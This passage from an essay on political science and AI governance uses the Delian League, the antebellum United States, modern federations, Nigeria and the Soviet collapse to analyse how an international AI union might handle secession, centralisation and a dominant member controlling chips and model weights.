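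In early March 1861 Congress tried to solve the problem with a stronger promise, approving an amendment that would have barred it from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Lincoln said he had no objection, but none of the seven states that had seceded came back. The amendment did not cover the territories, and it could not ensure that future northern majorities would appoint judges friendly to slavery or enforce the fugitive slave law. Equality with the free states in the Senate had been a more credible protection because it gave the slave states votes of their own, so they did not have to rely on a promise.

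### The price of leaving

In 1832 South Carolina had stood alone, but this time the southern states sent commissioners to persuade one another to secede. Seven left between 20 December 1860 and 1 February 1861. Leaving did not look especially risky. The outgoing president, James Buchanan, had told Congress that secession was unlawful but that the federal government had no power to force a state to stay. Many secessionists expected no war, or a short one.

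After southern forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, Lincoln called for 75,000 troops. Four more states seceded rather than help fight the seven that had already left. One of them was Virginia, whose convention had voted against secession less than two weeks before. The attempt to enforce membership therefore drove out some states that had chosen to stay, and led to a war that killed roughly 700,000 soldiers. The Confederacy lost, and in December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery without compensating the owners.

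Filippov and colleagues remark that only the Civil War established that federal law was supreme over state law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state could not leave unilaterally, but the Union's victory had already settled the matter. No state has tried to leave since, even though the federal government has become far more powerful than the one the South left.

In the model, every member knows what it would lose by leaving. In 1860 the southern states had to guess, and the president's denial that he had the power to coerce them encouraged them to guess low. Members of an AI union would have the same difficulty judging a penalty that nobody had ever applied. If the treaty allowed the other members to cut off a departing member's supply of new chips, that member might reasonably doubt that chipmakers would give up the sales. A union could reduce that doubt by regularly applying smaller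 penalties, or by having suppliers agree in advance to stop deliveries.

### Safeguards short of war

Bednar's theory is mostly about how to avoid relying on retaliation. Her alternatives are safeguards, institutions that detect or punish breaches, which she divides into four kinds. Structural safeguards, such as equal representation in the Senate, are built into the central government. The popular safeguard is voters who punish politicians for overstepping, the judicial safeguard is the courts, and the political safeguard is the party system. Bednar (2008) argues in *Coverage* that each has weaknesses but that they can reinforce one another and fill one another's gaps.

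Courts are best at handling small breaches that retaliation cannot deter, because striking down one law causes little disruption and does not threaten the union. But a court has no army and depends on other people to obey it. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories. The ruling would have made the Republicans' main policy impossible, but they refused to treat the question as settled and won the next presidential election.

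States could use their seats in the Senate to stop Congress from encroaching on them, but those seats did nothing to make a state pay its share. Voters could in principle punish either level of government, but they often benefit when their own state shirks, and the voters of Massachusetts replaced a legislature that had tried to pay. The union might have managed any one of these weaknesses, but in the 1850s the slave states lost their parity with the free states in the Senate, much of the North lost confidence in the Supreme Court, and the parties were breaking apart.

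Filippov and colleagues argue that the party system matters most, because it strongly affects whether politicians gain by upholding the constitution. A national candidate who needs votes in many regions will lose some by attacking one of them. Local politicians who need the national party's name and money to win their own elections will lose its support if they attack the union. Both therefore have a personal reason to compromise, whether or not they care about federalism.

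American politics worked somewhat like this until the 1850s. The Whigs and the Democrats competed in both the North and the South, and both tried to keep slavery out of national campaigns. The Whigs fell apart after Congress opened more of the West to slavery in 1854, and in 1860 the Democrats split and ran two candidates. The free states had 183 of the 303 electoral votes, and 152 were enough to win, so a party could take the presidency without any southern support, as the Republicans did that year.

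The timing supports the theory, though the causation may run partly the other way. The Whigs broke up because their voters already disagreed about slavery. If so, parties can contain ordinary regional quarrels but may fail when a conflict divides their own supporters. They also protect the union only while no region is large enough to win by itself.

### Which safeguards an AI union could have

Structural safeguards would be the easiest to copy. Members could hold equal votes on a governing board, divide the keys needed to use the weights, or require consent from several regions before a large training run. A veto over how the centre uses a model would protect each member, but a veto over the centre's income would let any one member paralyse the centre, as Rhode Island did.

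The union could also copy the import duty by putting a small charge on each advanced AI chip. Very few firms make these chips, so the charge would be easy to monitor, just as customs officers needed to watch only the ports. The manufacturers would pay the centre directly, which would give it an income without having to ask governments for money each year. The countries that host those manufacturers could still block the payments, so they would have more power over the union than their votes suggested.

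A court is feasible too, and it would be useful for minor breaches. If a member declared a data centre three months late, the court could suspend its access to the newest joint model for a month. Nobody would end the union over a late declaration, so without a court the members would probably ignore the breach and late declarations would become normal. The court would need evidence from inspectors, and a suspension might not matter to a member with better models of its own.

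Voters would be a much weaker safeguard. They cannot see a secret training run the way they can see a tax on tea, and they might approve of a run that put their country ahead. They also would not elect the centre, so they could punish it only through their own governments. Publishing inspection results would help a little, at least in countries with free elections and a free press.

The political safeguard would be almost entirely missing. No party competes for votes in both the United States and Japan, let alone China, and a politician can build a career in one country by blaming the others. Companies that sell in every member country would have some interest in keeping the union together, because they would lose money if it broke up, but they would also profit from weaker rules. The members could create a small substitute by requiring the head of the centre to win support from every region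 for both appointment and reappointment. That would give one official a personal reason to keep every region content, whereas in a federation with national parties thousands of politicians have such a reason, including many who work for the members.

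## How members lose control to the centre: the Delian League and six modern federations

A union can centralise in two ways. Its strongest member can take control by force, as Athens did in the fifth century BC, or the centre can gain power slowly and lawfully, as it has in most long-lived democratic federations. The other members of the Delian League paid for much of the force that Athens used against them.

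### From alliance to empire

In 480 and 479 BC an alliance of Greek cities under Sparta defeated a Persian invasion. The Greeks of the Aegean islands and the coast of what is now Turkey feared another attack and wanted to keep fighting, but they hated the Spartan commander. In 478 they asked Athens, which had the largest navy in Greece, to lead them instead. Historians call their new alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its treasury and held its meetings.

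According to the Athenian historian Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), the members of the Delian League were independent at first and made decisions in a common congress. Each probably had an equal vote. Athens decided which members would contribute ships and which would contribute money, and it supplied the treasurers and commanders. The members swore to have the same friends and enemies, and dropped lumps of iron into the sea, probably to show that the alliance would last as long as the iron stayed at the bottom. In *The Fifth-Century Athenian Empire*, the historian Moses Finley thinks neither Athens nor its allies foresaw what would happen if a member tried to leave.

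Athens forced Carystus, a city on the island of Euboea, to join the Delian League. When Naxos withdrew, probably between 475 and 465 BC, Athens besieged it until it rejoined. Thucydides describes this as the first time Athens broke the terms of the alliance by subjugating a member, and adds that the same later happened to the others. By about 466 the League had destroyed a Persian fleet of 200 ships at the Eurymedon river, which removed the main threat it was founded to meet, but it continued as before.

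In 465 BC Thasos, the richest island in the northern Aegean, withdrew from the League after a quarrel with Athens over a mine and some trading posts on the nearby mainland. Athens defeated the Thasian fleet and besieged the island for more than two years. Thasos asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt kept the Spartans at home. When it surrendered, Thasos gave up its ships, walls, ports and mine, and had to pay a large indemnity and then tribute every year.

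In 454 BC, by the usual dating, Athens moved the treasury from Delos to the Acropolis. According to Plutarch, who wrote more than five centuries later, another member, Samos, had proposed the move. Many historians treat the move as the point at which the alliance became an empire. Finley disagrees because Athens had been coercing members for years, and he calls the move a symbol of power Athens already had.

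### Paying instead of sailing

Thucydides reports that most revolts began with members that owed ships, money or service, because Athens collected these debts harshly. He blames the members for their own weakness, because most of them chose to pay money instead of sending ships so that they could avoid long campaigns. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and members that later revolted had neither the resources nor the experience to fight Athens.

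A trireme, the standard warship, had a crew of about 200, including 170 rowers who needed regular training. A city that stopped sending ships lost its trained crews too, and many of its rowers found work in the Athenian fleet. Plutarch adds that the Athenian general Cimon accepted "empty ships" (ships without crews) from members that did not want to serve, while he kept the Athenians in training. Blackman (1969), in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, suspects that Plutarch exaggerated Cimon's role but accepts the detail about empty ships.

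Paying was also cheaper than supplying ships. Finley calculates that, at half a drachma a day for each rower, the crews of ten triremes cost about 5 talents (30,000 drachmas) a month. Byzantium, one of the larger payers, owed 15 or 16 talents a year, which would have paid those crews for just over three months. Blackman adds that the members had built many of their ships shortly before 480 and that a trireme lasted little more than 20 years. By the 460s or 450s many cities would have had to replace much of their fleets at about the same time, so a fixed annual payment must have looked attractive.

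Each city that switched from supplying ships to paying money saved money and made Athens only slightly stronger. Once most of them had switched, Athens controlled nearly all the ships. The payments in surviving records total a little under 400 talents in a normal year. At half a drachma per man per day, 400 talents would have paid the crews of 160 triremes for a five-month season.

Historians dispute parts of Thucydides's account. Finley doubts that the members simply disliked serving abroad, since they had fought away from home before. He thinks they became reluctant because they were now serving Athens on its terms. He also thinks Athens controlled the combined fleet almost from the start. If so, the cities gave up their ships partly because they had already lost control of how Athens used them. Blackman sees more genuine cooperation in the early years. He also notes that Thucydides sets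 out to explain why members revolted, but mostly explains why they began paying money instead of supplying ships and why their revolts failed.

Thucydides gives 460 talents as the League's first assessment, but the figure is in doubt. Finley does not find it credible, while Blackman thinks it includes a cash value for the ships. On either view, members without fleets were less able to resist, which is the point that matters most for other unions. Their motives for giving up the fleets are much less certain.

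### Were the members that kept ships any safer?

By the middle of the century only Samos, Chios and Lesbos were still sending ships regularly. Samos revolted in 440 with 70 warships, 50 of them fit to fight, and Athens took about a year to defeat it, using perhaps more than 150 ships of its own. Athens also ordered Chios and Lesbos to help, and they sent 25 ships in the first year and 30 in the second. Samos had to surrender its fleet and pay an indemnity, but Chios and Lesbos received no share of the money.

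Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, revolted in 428 BC. Its envoys told the Spartans that the League's members had been unable to unite in their own defence because so many of them had votes. The envoys were asking for Sparta's help and so had reason to excuse their city's long service to Athens, but the events at Samos support their claim. Thucydides records that after Mytilene's defeat Athens executed more than a thousand men, demolished the walls, seized the ships and divided most of the island's land among Athenian shareholders.

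A member with a fleet was therefore hard to subdue, but no member could defeat Athens alone. In the model's terms, the members needed a shared trigger, such as an agreement that all of them would stop contributing if Athens attacked any one of them. They could have made that agreement at their congress, but they seem never to have done so. Members that had already given up their ships could have done little more than withhold money.

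Athens could also use its navy for purposes unrelated to Persia. Finley describes an Athenian decree of 426 that allowed Methone to import a fixed amount of grain from Byzantium each year, provided it registered with Athenian officials at the straits leading to the Black Sea. Aphytis received similar permission. Those officials could have cut any Greek city off from Black Sea grain.

### Slow centralisation in six federations

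Modern federations have centralised without sieges. *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) measures how far this went in Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. All six are long-established, constitutionally stable and continuously democratic. The researchers scored who controlled each of 22 policy fields, such as health care, defence and criminal law, at ten-year intervals from each federation's founding to 2010. Scores run from 1, for exclusive control by the central government, to 7, for exclusive control by the states, provinces or cantons, with 4 for equal control.

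Each field received a legislative score for who made the law and an administrative score for who carried it out, because a state that cannot write a law may still decide how to apply it. Five fiscal scores covered what share of its revenue a member raised itself, how restricted it was in raising that revenue, what share came from conditional central grants, how strict the conditions were, and how free the member was to borrow. A member that raised less than 15% of its own revenue scored 1 on the first measure, and one that raised at least 90% scored 7.

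These scores depend on judgement. The researchers read statutes, court rulings and earlier scholarship, and asked outside experts to check their coding. The method is still clearly better than comparing budgets alone, because a state that spends large sums exactly as the centre instructs has little autonomy.

*Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (2019) analyses the project's 3,871 scores. Every federation except Canada became more centralised in law-making, administration and finance. All the legislative changes in Australia and Switzerland shifted power to the centre, as did 89% of those in the United States. Most of the changes were small, and more than three-quarters of the legislative ones moved a score by one point. By 2010 five of the six federations averaged about 3 for law-making, which means the centre predominated, while Canada was a full point higher.

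Switzerland centralised power mainly through constitutional amendments, while court rulings were crucial in the United States. The central governments of Australia and the United States first expanded their own revenue, then offered some of it to the states with conditions on how to spend it. But American states and Swiss cantons lost much less autonomy in finance than in law-making. In 2010 they still raised a high share of their revenue themselves, though they spent more of their effort administering federal policies.

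### Why Canada went the other way

Canada began as the most centralised of the four federations founded before the First World War, and by 2010 it was the least centralised of all six. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this to several conditions acting together. Canada has few provinces, most of them large, with strong governments and economies only weakly tied to one another. Many people identify strongly with their province, above all in Quebec, which regards itself as a nation. Provincial powers have also become less uniform since the 1960s, with Quebec in particular controlling more than other provinces.

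Elsewhere, people came to identify more with the federation or already did so at its founding, and they increasingly expected uniform public services. Both helped the centre, as did economic integration. Where the highest courts settled disputes between the levels of government, their preferences also had a strong influence. The researchers found only mild support for the idea that wars and economic crises drive centralisation, because many changes happened without them and governments sometimes reversed wartime measures afterwards. They also found limited support for the theory that national parties drive centralisation.

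Constitutional design affected how power moved but had little effect on which way it moved or how much. Australia and Switzerland require a referendum to change the constitution, yet they were among the federations that centralised most. The constitutions of Australia, Switzerland and the United States leave the members all powers not given to the centre, but this did not prevent centralisation. Canada's constitution has no such clause for the provinces, and they still gained power.

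That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a careful treaty will protect the members of an AI union, but six cases are too few to separate the effects of so many causes. All six federations also had elections and courts throughout, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without them. It also cannot test whether safeguards or national parties help a union survive, because the researchers chose only federations that had survived. The scores show where power went, but not whether the members were right to object. A canton that votes to let the centre regulate railways loses some autonomy but may get what it wanted.

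An AI union would lack some of the causes of this slow centralisation. Few people would feel loyal to an international AI agency, or expect it to provide their pensions and health care. Pressure to centralise would more likely come from companies that wanted one safety test instead of ten, or from members whose systems all depended on the same model. The centre might start by writing the test, then decide which laboratories could administer it, and later refuse approval to models trained without its permission. Members could accept each step for good reasons and still end up with little left to decide.

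### Speed, reversal and what the members kept

Athens used force against other members within about a decade of the League's founding, and after about fifty years only Chios and one city on Lesbos still supplied ships regularly. In the United States, power moved to the centre over more than two centuries, though faster in some periods, such as the 1930s. Slow change gives members time to notice and organise, but when each step is small, they have less reason to fight it.

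The League's members had no lawful way to regain control. Athens lost its empire only when Sparta defeated it in 404, with the help of Persian money. When Athens founded a second league in 378 or 377, its decree barred Athenians from acquiring houses or land in allied territory by any means. Finley takes the blunt wording as a sign of how bitterly the allies remembered the first league. In Canada, by contrast, power moved back to the provinces without a war, and Germany and India have also decentralised law-making very slightly since 1980. But large reversals were rare in the six federations.

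The biggest difference is what the members could still do for themselves. A Swiss canton has its own taxes, officials and police, so it could go on governing if the centre stopped working. It also elects members of the body that makes federal law. Most cities in the League kept local governments, but they had no navy, and Athenian courts tried some of their criminal cases. For a time, Athens took away their right to coin money.

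### Money without capability in an AI project

A member of a joint AI project could make the same mistake as the League's cities, for equally sensible reasons. Suppose a country pays a tenth of the project's costs and provides land, buildings and electricity for a data centre. The leading country supplies the chips and most of the researchers, and its engineers hold the keys that decrypt the weights. The smaller country closes its national laboratory because it was expensive and falling behind, and its best researchers take jobs with the project, much as the rowers went to work for Athens.

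Then the leading country breaks a promise, perhaps by keeping the newest model to itself for six months. The smaller country could withhold its next payment, but by then the project may earn enough from its models to manage without it. Seizing the data centre would give the smaller country chips but not usable weights, and it would have few people able to train a replacement. Cutting off the electricity would hurt the project, but the leader could move the work to other sites. A vote on the project's board, whether equal or weighted by investment, would give the smaller country no way to enforce a decision that the leader ignored.

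A member would be better placed to leave if it had kept a working research team, some chips under its own control and a copy of the model's weights that its staff had already run. It could then go on using the current model after leaving, though it would probably fall behind the leader. Each of these assets depends on the others. Chips without researchers are like the empty ships that, according to Plutarch, some allies gave Athens instead of serving themselves, and a member can't use encrypted weights without the keys.

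Members would be tempted to give up this capability more often than the Greek allies were, because triremes lasted about 20 years and AI chips fall behind within a few. Each time, a member would have to choose between buying new chips and sending the money to the centre. The founding treaty could require each member to spend part of its contribution on chips and staff at home. It could also require those staff to run every new model without the centre's help, since an untested copy may not work when the member needs it.

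Funding ten national teams for this protection leaves less money for the joint laboratory, and the extra teams and copies of the weights make theft and secret training harder to prevent. A union that exists mainly to prevent dangerous AI might reasonably accept fewer independent teams than one that exists mainly to share the benefits, but its members should then expect less power over the centre.

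The comparison with Greece has limits. A country may have other ways to resist, such as nuclear weapons or control of a product the leader cannot easily replace. Even without a frontier laboratory, the Netherlands could threaten to block sales of ASML's lithography machines. But AI capability may lose its value faster than a fleet did. An old trireme could still ram a new one, whereas a copy of last year's model might be little use against a laboratory whose newer systems are speeding up its research.

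Even members that kept capable laboratories would need to act together. The leader could offer some of them early access to its next model if they stayed when another left, much as Athens used ships from Chios and Lesbos against Samos. A shared trigger for withdrawal would help members refuse such offers, provided that enough of their chips were in their own countries for a joint withdrawal to matter.

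## One member larger than the rest: Nigeria, the Soviet Union and Russia

Athens used its superior strength to hold the Delian League together. A dominant member can also break up a union, sometimes without meaning to. Much of the evidence comes from ethnofederations, federations where at least one region is the designated home of an ethnic group, as Quebec is for French-speaking Canadians.

Hale (2004), in *Divided We Stand*, compared all the ethnofederations he could identify since the Second World War, apart from a few island microstates. Each had a federal constitution, direct regional elections and at least a minimal level of democracy. He counts a region as dominant if it has more than half of the country's population, or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than the next largest region's. He concedes that the 20-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

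By his definition, a federation collapsed if, for at least a year, the centre lost control of more than half of its ethnic minority regions or a civil war suspended normal government across the country. Losing one region counts only if it was the only minority region, so Russia did not count as collapsing when Chechnya won temporary independence in the 1990s.

Seven of the 14 federations with a dominant region collapsed, while none of the 13 without one did. The seven were the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Nigeria's First Republic, Pakistan in 1971 and two short-lived unions that included Senegal. If seven collapses had fallen at random among the 27 cases, the chance that all seven would be federations with a dominant region is about one in 260. That figure overstates the evidence, because the three communist federations fell within about two years of each other and for related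 reasons. Counting them as a single case raises the chance to about one in 67, which is still fairly strong evidence.

### Why size is dangerous

Hale gives three reasons. A dominant region's government can become a rival centre of power. It has its own officials and budget, and its elected leaders represent so many people that they can plausibly claim to speak for the whole country. If they defy the central government, some ministers and army officers may side with them, and suppressing them would do great damage. The leaders may only want a better deal for their region, but the central government can collapse in the struggle.

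A dominant region also makes it harder for smaller members to trust the centre. Suppose the centre promises a small region more money, and the dominant region refuses to pay. The centre can survive the small region's anger more easily than the loss of half the country, so it will probably break its promise. The small region can foresee this and will doubt the promise even if the centre is sincere.

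Finally, a dominant region is almost a state already. It has borders, a parliament and ministries, so its politicians can argue that it would do better alone, and they would not have to build a new government. If the same people were divided among ten regions, anyone who wanted to lead them out of the union would need ten governments to agree.

### Nigeria breaks up the North

Nigeria became independent from Britain in 1960 with three regions. The Hausa-Fulani were the largest group in the Northern Region, while the Yoruba predominated in the West and the Igbo in the East. The North had about 55% of the population and more than half of the seats in the federal parliament, so a party that won every northern seat could in principle govern without any seats elsewhere. In 1963 the government created a fourth region from part of the West, which left the North as large as before.

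In January 1966 a group of mostly Igbo army officers killed the prime minister and the premier of the North. An Igbo general took power and tried to abolish the regions. Northern officers killed him in a second coup in July, and mobs in the North massacred thousands of Igbo. The Eastern Region seceded in May 1967 as the Republic of Biafra. The war that followed lasted until January 1970 and killed hundreds of thousands of people, many through starvation.

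Three days before the secession, Nigeria's new military ruler, Yakubu Gowon, announced that 12 states, six of them in the North, would replace the four regions. He blamed the country's instability on its "present structural imbalance", which Hale cites as evidence that Nigerian leaders saw the problem much as he does. But Gowon also wanted to weaken the East. His plan split that region into three, which left the Igbo state with no coast and little of the oil, and gave the East's smaller ethnic groups a reason to side with him. So the reform that Hale credits with stabilising Nigeria also helped provoke the secession, and Gowon had to win a war before he could apply it everywhere.

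Later governments kept dividing the states, and since 1996 there have been 36, plus the capital territory. No government now represents the whole North, and many ambitious northern politicians compete for control of their own states. The 1979 constitution also required a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states, which nobody could do in the North alone. Nigeria has since had more coups, recurrent riots and a long Islamist insurgency, but not another war of secession like Biafra's.

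But the smaller states are weaker against the centre, and most depend on their share of the oil revenue the federal government collects. Rotimi Suberu, a Nigeria specialist cited in Bakke and Wibbels's *Diversity, Disparity, and Civil Conflict in Federal States* (2006), calls federalism the "lifeblood" of the country's survival but considers this concentration of money a source of conflict.

### How Russia undermined the Soviet Union

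The Soviet Union had 15 republics, and the Russian republic held 147 million of its 287 million people. For decades the Communist Party prevented Russia from becoming a rival centre. Unlike the other republics, Russia had no Party branch or academy of sciences of its own. It also sold oil and gas to the rest of the union far below world prices. Hale (2005) explains in *The Makeup and Breakup of Ethnofederal States* that Soviet leaders disadvantaged Russia in these ways partly to avoid frightening the smaller nationalities.

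Russia's leaders had little reason to object while the Party controlled their careers. That changed in March 1990, when Russians elected a parliament for their republic. Its members narrowly chose Boris Yeltsin as leader on the third ballot. In June they declared Russia sovereign, claiming the resources on its territory and giving its laws priority over Soviet ones. Hale thinks the new incentives mattered more than Yeltsin's personality, because Yeltsin's conservative predecessor had proposed the first draft of the declaration.

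The Russian republic then tried to take control of the centre's money. Its officials told the managers of local Soviet state bank branches that they could become the owners if they registered with a new Russian central bank. Many did, and the Soviet banking system broke up. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was trying to negotiate a looser union treaty at the time, and Yeltsin was taking away the money and authority that Gorbachev needed to make his offers to the smaller republics believable.

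In August 1991 Communist hardliners attempted a coup, partly because they thought Gorbachev was surrendering the Soviet government to Russia. Voters had elected Yeltsin president of Russia two months earlier, and he used that authority to claim command of army and security police units on Russian soil. Few officers fully accepted his command, but important units refused to attack him and the coup failed. Afterwards nobody could be sure of controlling the whole Soviet army.

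Yeltsin's victory alarmed Ukraine, the second-largest republic. Russians took the leading positions in the temporary Soviet government, and when Ukraine called a referendum on independence, Yeltsin's press secretary and vice-president threatened to claim some of its territory. Ukraine's leader, Leonid Kravchuk, asked publicly whether such institutions could protect the other republics. On 1 December Ukrainians voted overwhelmingly to leave. Leaders in Central Asia still wanted a smaller union, but within days Russia joined Ukraine and Belarus in dissolving the Soviet Union, which left four new countries with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory.

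Hughes (2017), in *Federalism in Eastern Europe during and after Communism*, doubts explanations based on the design of communist federations, because that design had lasted for decades. He gives more weight to Gorbachev's reforms, his reluctance to use force and pressure from abroad. Much of this is consistent with Hale's argument. Russia had always been the largest republic, but its leaders had voters to please and a reason to challenge the centre only after the reforms. A dominant member may therefore look harmless for a long time and become dangerous after one election.

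### Why Russia itself held together

The new Russian Federation looked in some ways like a smaller Soviet Union. It contained 32 ethnic regions that covered 53% of its land, its economy was in crisis, and many observers expected it to break up too. But most ethnic Russians lived in 57 ordinary regions that had no common government.

The governors of those regions made many of the complaints that Yeltsin had once made against Gorbachev. They thought the ethnic republics received more money and autonomy than their own regions did. One region, Sverdlovsk, declared itself the Urals Republic in 1993. After a financial crash in August 1998, many regions controlled prices or stopped goods from leaving their territory, and some introduced crude currencies. A leading newspaper estimated in 2000 that up to 30% of regional legislation broke federal law.

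Yeltsin dealt with the regions one at a time. His government signed 42 treaties with individual regions and gave money to those that were loyal or troublesome. When Sverdlovsk tried to bring its neighbours into a larger Urals Republic, Yeltsin won over one of them, Orenburg, with a separate agreement. Only Chechnya made a serious attempt to leave, and Russia fought two wars there.

Hughes offers other reasons why Russia survived. Ethnic Russians were 81.5% of its population, compared with 51% of the Soviet Union's. Most of the ethnic republics received more from the federal budget than they paid in, and Tatarstan, one of the most assertive, was surrounded by Russian regions. These conditions made secession less attractive, so comparing Russia with the Soviet Union cannot isolate the effect of dividing ethnic Russians among many regions. Hale replies that such factors explain why minorities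 stayed in Russia, but not why Russia turned against the Soviet Union. That is a good answer for the Soviet collapse, but it doesn't show how much dividing ethnic Russians helped Russia survive.

The treaties with the regions were never part of the constitution, so they depended on the president who had signed them. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and within months grouped the regions into seven districts under his own envoys. He also removed the governors from the upper house of parliament, where they could meet and organise. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in 2004, he replaced direct elections for governor with presidential nomination. The governors could not organise effective resistance, just as they had been unable to unite against Yeltsin. Dividing the largest group had protected Russia from break-up but made it easier for the centre to take over.

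De Figueiredo and colleagues see strong parallels between Russia and the United States under the Articles of Confederation. The disobedient regions of the 1990s do resemble the American states that ignored Congress's requests for money. But the American states designed a stronger central government themselves and kept some protection against it, while Putin imposed one on the Russian regions. Their argument implies that the regions should now want to leave, but none has left, probably because any region considering it could see from Chechnya how severely it would be punished.

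### What has happened since 2004

Several of the federations Hale studied have since provided a further test. The population shares below are approximate, and those for Serbia and Montenegro exclude Kosovo.

| Federation | Largest region | Next largest | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | Serbia, 92% | Montenegro, 8% | Dissolved in 2006 |
| Bosnia | Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, 63% | Republika Srpska, 35% | Survived |
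| Belgium | Flanders, 58% | Wallonia, 32% | Survived |
| Ethiopia | Oromia, 37% | Amhara, 23% | Civil war, 2020–22 |

In May 2006, 55.5% of voters in Montenegro chose independence, just over the required 55%, and it left its union with Serbia without a war. Because Montenegro was the union's only minority member, its departure counts as a collapse by Hale's definition and raises his total to eight of 14. Another three of the 14 (Indonesia, Cameroon and Pakistan) had abolished their ethnofederal systems by 2004. Hale records these as survivals because the states continued to exist, but their regions lost their federal powers.

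Hale wrote in 2004 that no federation with a dominant region had lasted even close to 20 years. The three remaining cases, Belgium, Bosnia and Tanzania, have now lasted for about 30, so a dominant member does not always cause a union to collapse.

Outsiders did much to keep the peace in Bosnia after the war of 1992–95. According to Hughes, the peacekeeping force began with 60,000 troops, and a foreign High Representative can impose laws and dismiss elected officials. By about 2012 the force had shrunk to under 600, and war had not returned.

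Belgium had no such supervision. Its constitution requires equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister, even though Dutch speakers are the majority. As a result, the country sometimes goes more than a year without a full government. But an independent Flanders would probably lose Brussels, its capital, where most people speak French, so the Flemish have a reason to stay even though they have to share power.

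Ethiopia had no dominant region, yet a war between its federal government and Tigray, a region with about 6% of the population, killed hundreds of thousands of people. Tigray's ruling party had led the national government from 1991 until 2018 and had great influence in the army. It then refused to join the new ruling party and held a regional election that the federal authorities had forbidden. Fighting began two months after the election.

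Strictly speaking, Ethiopia did not collapse, because the central government kept control of most regions and held a national election during the war. It may not have qualified for Hale's study by then, since he required a rating of at least "partially free" from the American organisation Freedom House, which had rated Ethiopia "not free" for about ten years. Still, it would be wrong to count a war on that scale as a success for his theory. Population was a poor measure of Tigray's strength, and its leaders were reacting to a shift in power that a census could not have shown.

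A newer study, *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence*, covers all multi-ethnic countries between 1989 and 2019. It recommends combining regional autonomy with a central government that includes all the main groups to reduce violence within regions. Ethiopia's central government had become less inclusive by 2020, at least from Tigray's point of view.

### How far the finding can be trusted

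With only 27 cases, one coding decision can matter a lot. Experts disagree about whether Mexico and Cameroon were ethnic federations, but Hale's main result holds with or without them. The coding of Yugoslavia matters more. Serbia had 42% of the population and Croatia 20%, so Serbia passed the test by only two points. The 1974 constitution also treated Kosovo and Vojvodina, two provinces within Serbia, as constituent units. Counting them separately lowers Serbia's share to about 25% and makes Yugoslavia a federation that collapsed without a dominant region. Hale's choice is defensible, because Serbia had stripped both provinces of their autonomy by 1990, but the result is less clear-cut than "none of 13" suggests.

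The study is also limited to federations with ethnic regions. The German Empire of 1871 was a mostly German-speaking federation in which Prussia had about 60% of the population. It lasted until Germany lost the First World War. The Prussian prime minister was usually also the imperial chancellor, and Prussia could veto constitutional amendments. Prussia therefore had little reason to set up a rival to a centre it largely controlled. An AI union could survive in the same way, but its members would not share control in any useful sense.

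Wealth can divide a federation as well. Slovenia had 8.4% of Yugoslavia's population in the late 1980s but produced 16.8% of its income, and it wanted to pay less into the federal budget. Bakke and Wibbels studied conflict in 22 federations between 1978 and 2000, measuring armed conflict, ethnic rebellion and protest separately. They argue that no federal design keeps the peace everywhere, because the effects of regional control over money, transfers between regions and having the same party in power at both levels depend on a country's income and ethnic make-up.

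Bakke and Wibbels's statistical model scored 0.987 at separating years of armed conflict from other years, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.985 when they removed the terms that let the effects of federal arrangements vary between societies. Such a small difference is a little disappointing, because those terms express the paper's central idea. Bakke and Wibbels also could not determine whether richer or poorer ethnic regions were more likely to rebel.

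*Inequality and Conflict in Federations* (Deiwiks, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2012) covers individual regions in 31 federations between 1991 and 2005. In very unequal federations, relatively rich and relatively poor regions were both more likely to see secessionist conflict. A rich region may resent paying for the others, and a poor one may think the union keeps it poor. An AI union would be extremely unequal because one member would supply most of the technology.

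### Would the United States be a dominant member?

For an AI union, the most relevant measures of size are chips and the ability to train leading models. American companies lead on both, so the United States would easily pass Hale's test in a union with its allies. If China joined, the United States would probably still pass on chips, even though Nvidia sells some of its output abroad. The test is harder to apply to models, because a lead of several months cannot be converted into a share.

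Suppose a joint agency licenses large training runs and owns three data centres, two of them in the United States. A new president who campaigned against the agreement could tell the managers of those two sites that American law comes first, and that they can keep the equipment if they register with an American regulator. Yeltsin's officials made the Soviet bank managers much the same offer. Many of the engineers would be American citizens and would have to decide whose orders to obey. Unlike the head of the agency, the president would also have won a national election.

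Smaller members would have trouble trusting the agency long before that happened. If the agency had promised to give Japan every new model on the same day as the United States, and Washington objected, it would have to choose between breaking its promise and risking most of its chips. American politicians might also complain that shared models were a subsidy to foreigners, much as Yeltsin complained about cheap Russian oil.

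A country is also much better prepared to leave an AI agency than a region is to leave a federation. Russian politicians had to persuade voters that Russia could exist apart from the Soviet Union, whereas Americans already know that the United States can exist without an AI agency.

### Dividing American capability

Although American AI capability is spread across several companies, the United States only weakly resembles Nigeria after 1967, because all of the companies answer to one government. Gowon abolished the government of the Northern Region, which left no authority that could give orders to the whole North. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had separate votes in an AI union, no one of them could speak for American industry, but the US government could still forbid all three to share their weights.

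The division would have to reduce what the US government can control, for example by spreading large data centres and the keys to the model weights across several countries. Gowon imposed his division as a military ruler, but no AI union could force one on the United States. The US government would have to agree to it, presumably in return for something it wanted, such as limits on Chinese training runs that inspectors could verify.

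Even then, capability could become concentrated again. The populations of Nigeria's states change slowly, but one AI company might pull far ahead of the others within a year and become a dominant member. The centre could manage several evenly matched companies more easily, perhaps too easily. It could offer one company extra chips and another a faster licence, as Yeltsin made separate deals with Russia's regions, until none would join the others in opposing it.

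Recruiting more countries would do little to reduce American dominance. Hale suggests that the European Union becomes safer as it grows, because Germany's share shrinks. But a member with 70% of the chips would still have more than half even if the other members doubled their supply. Adding dozens of countries without large data centres would barely change its share.

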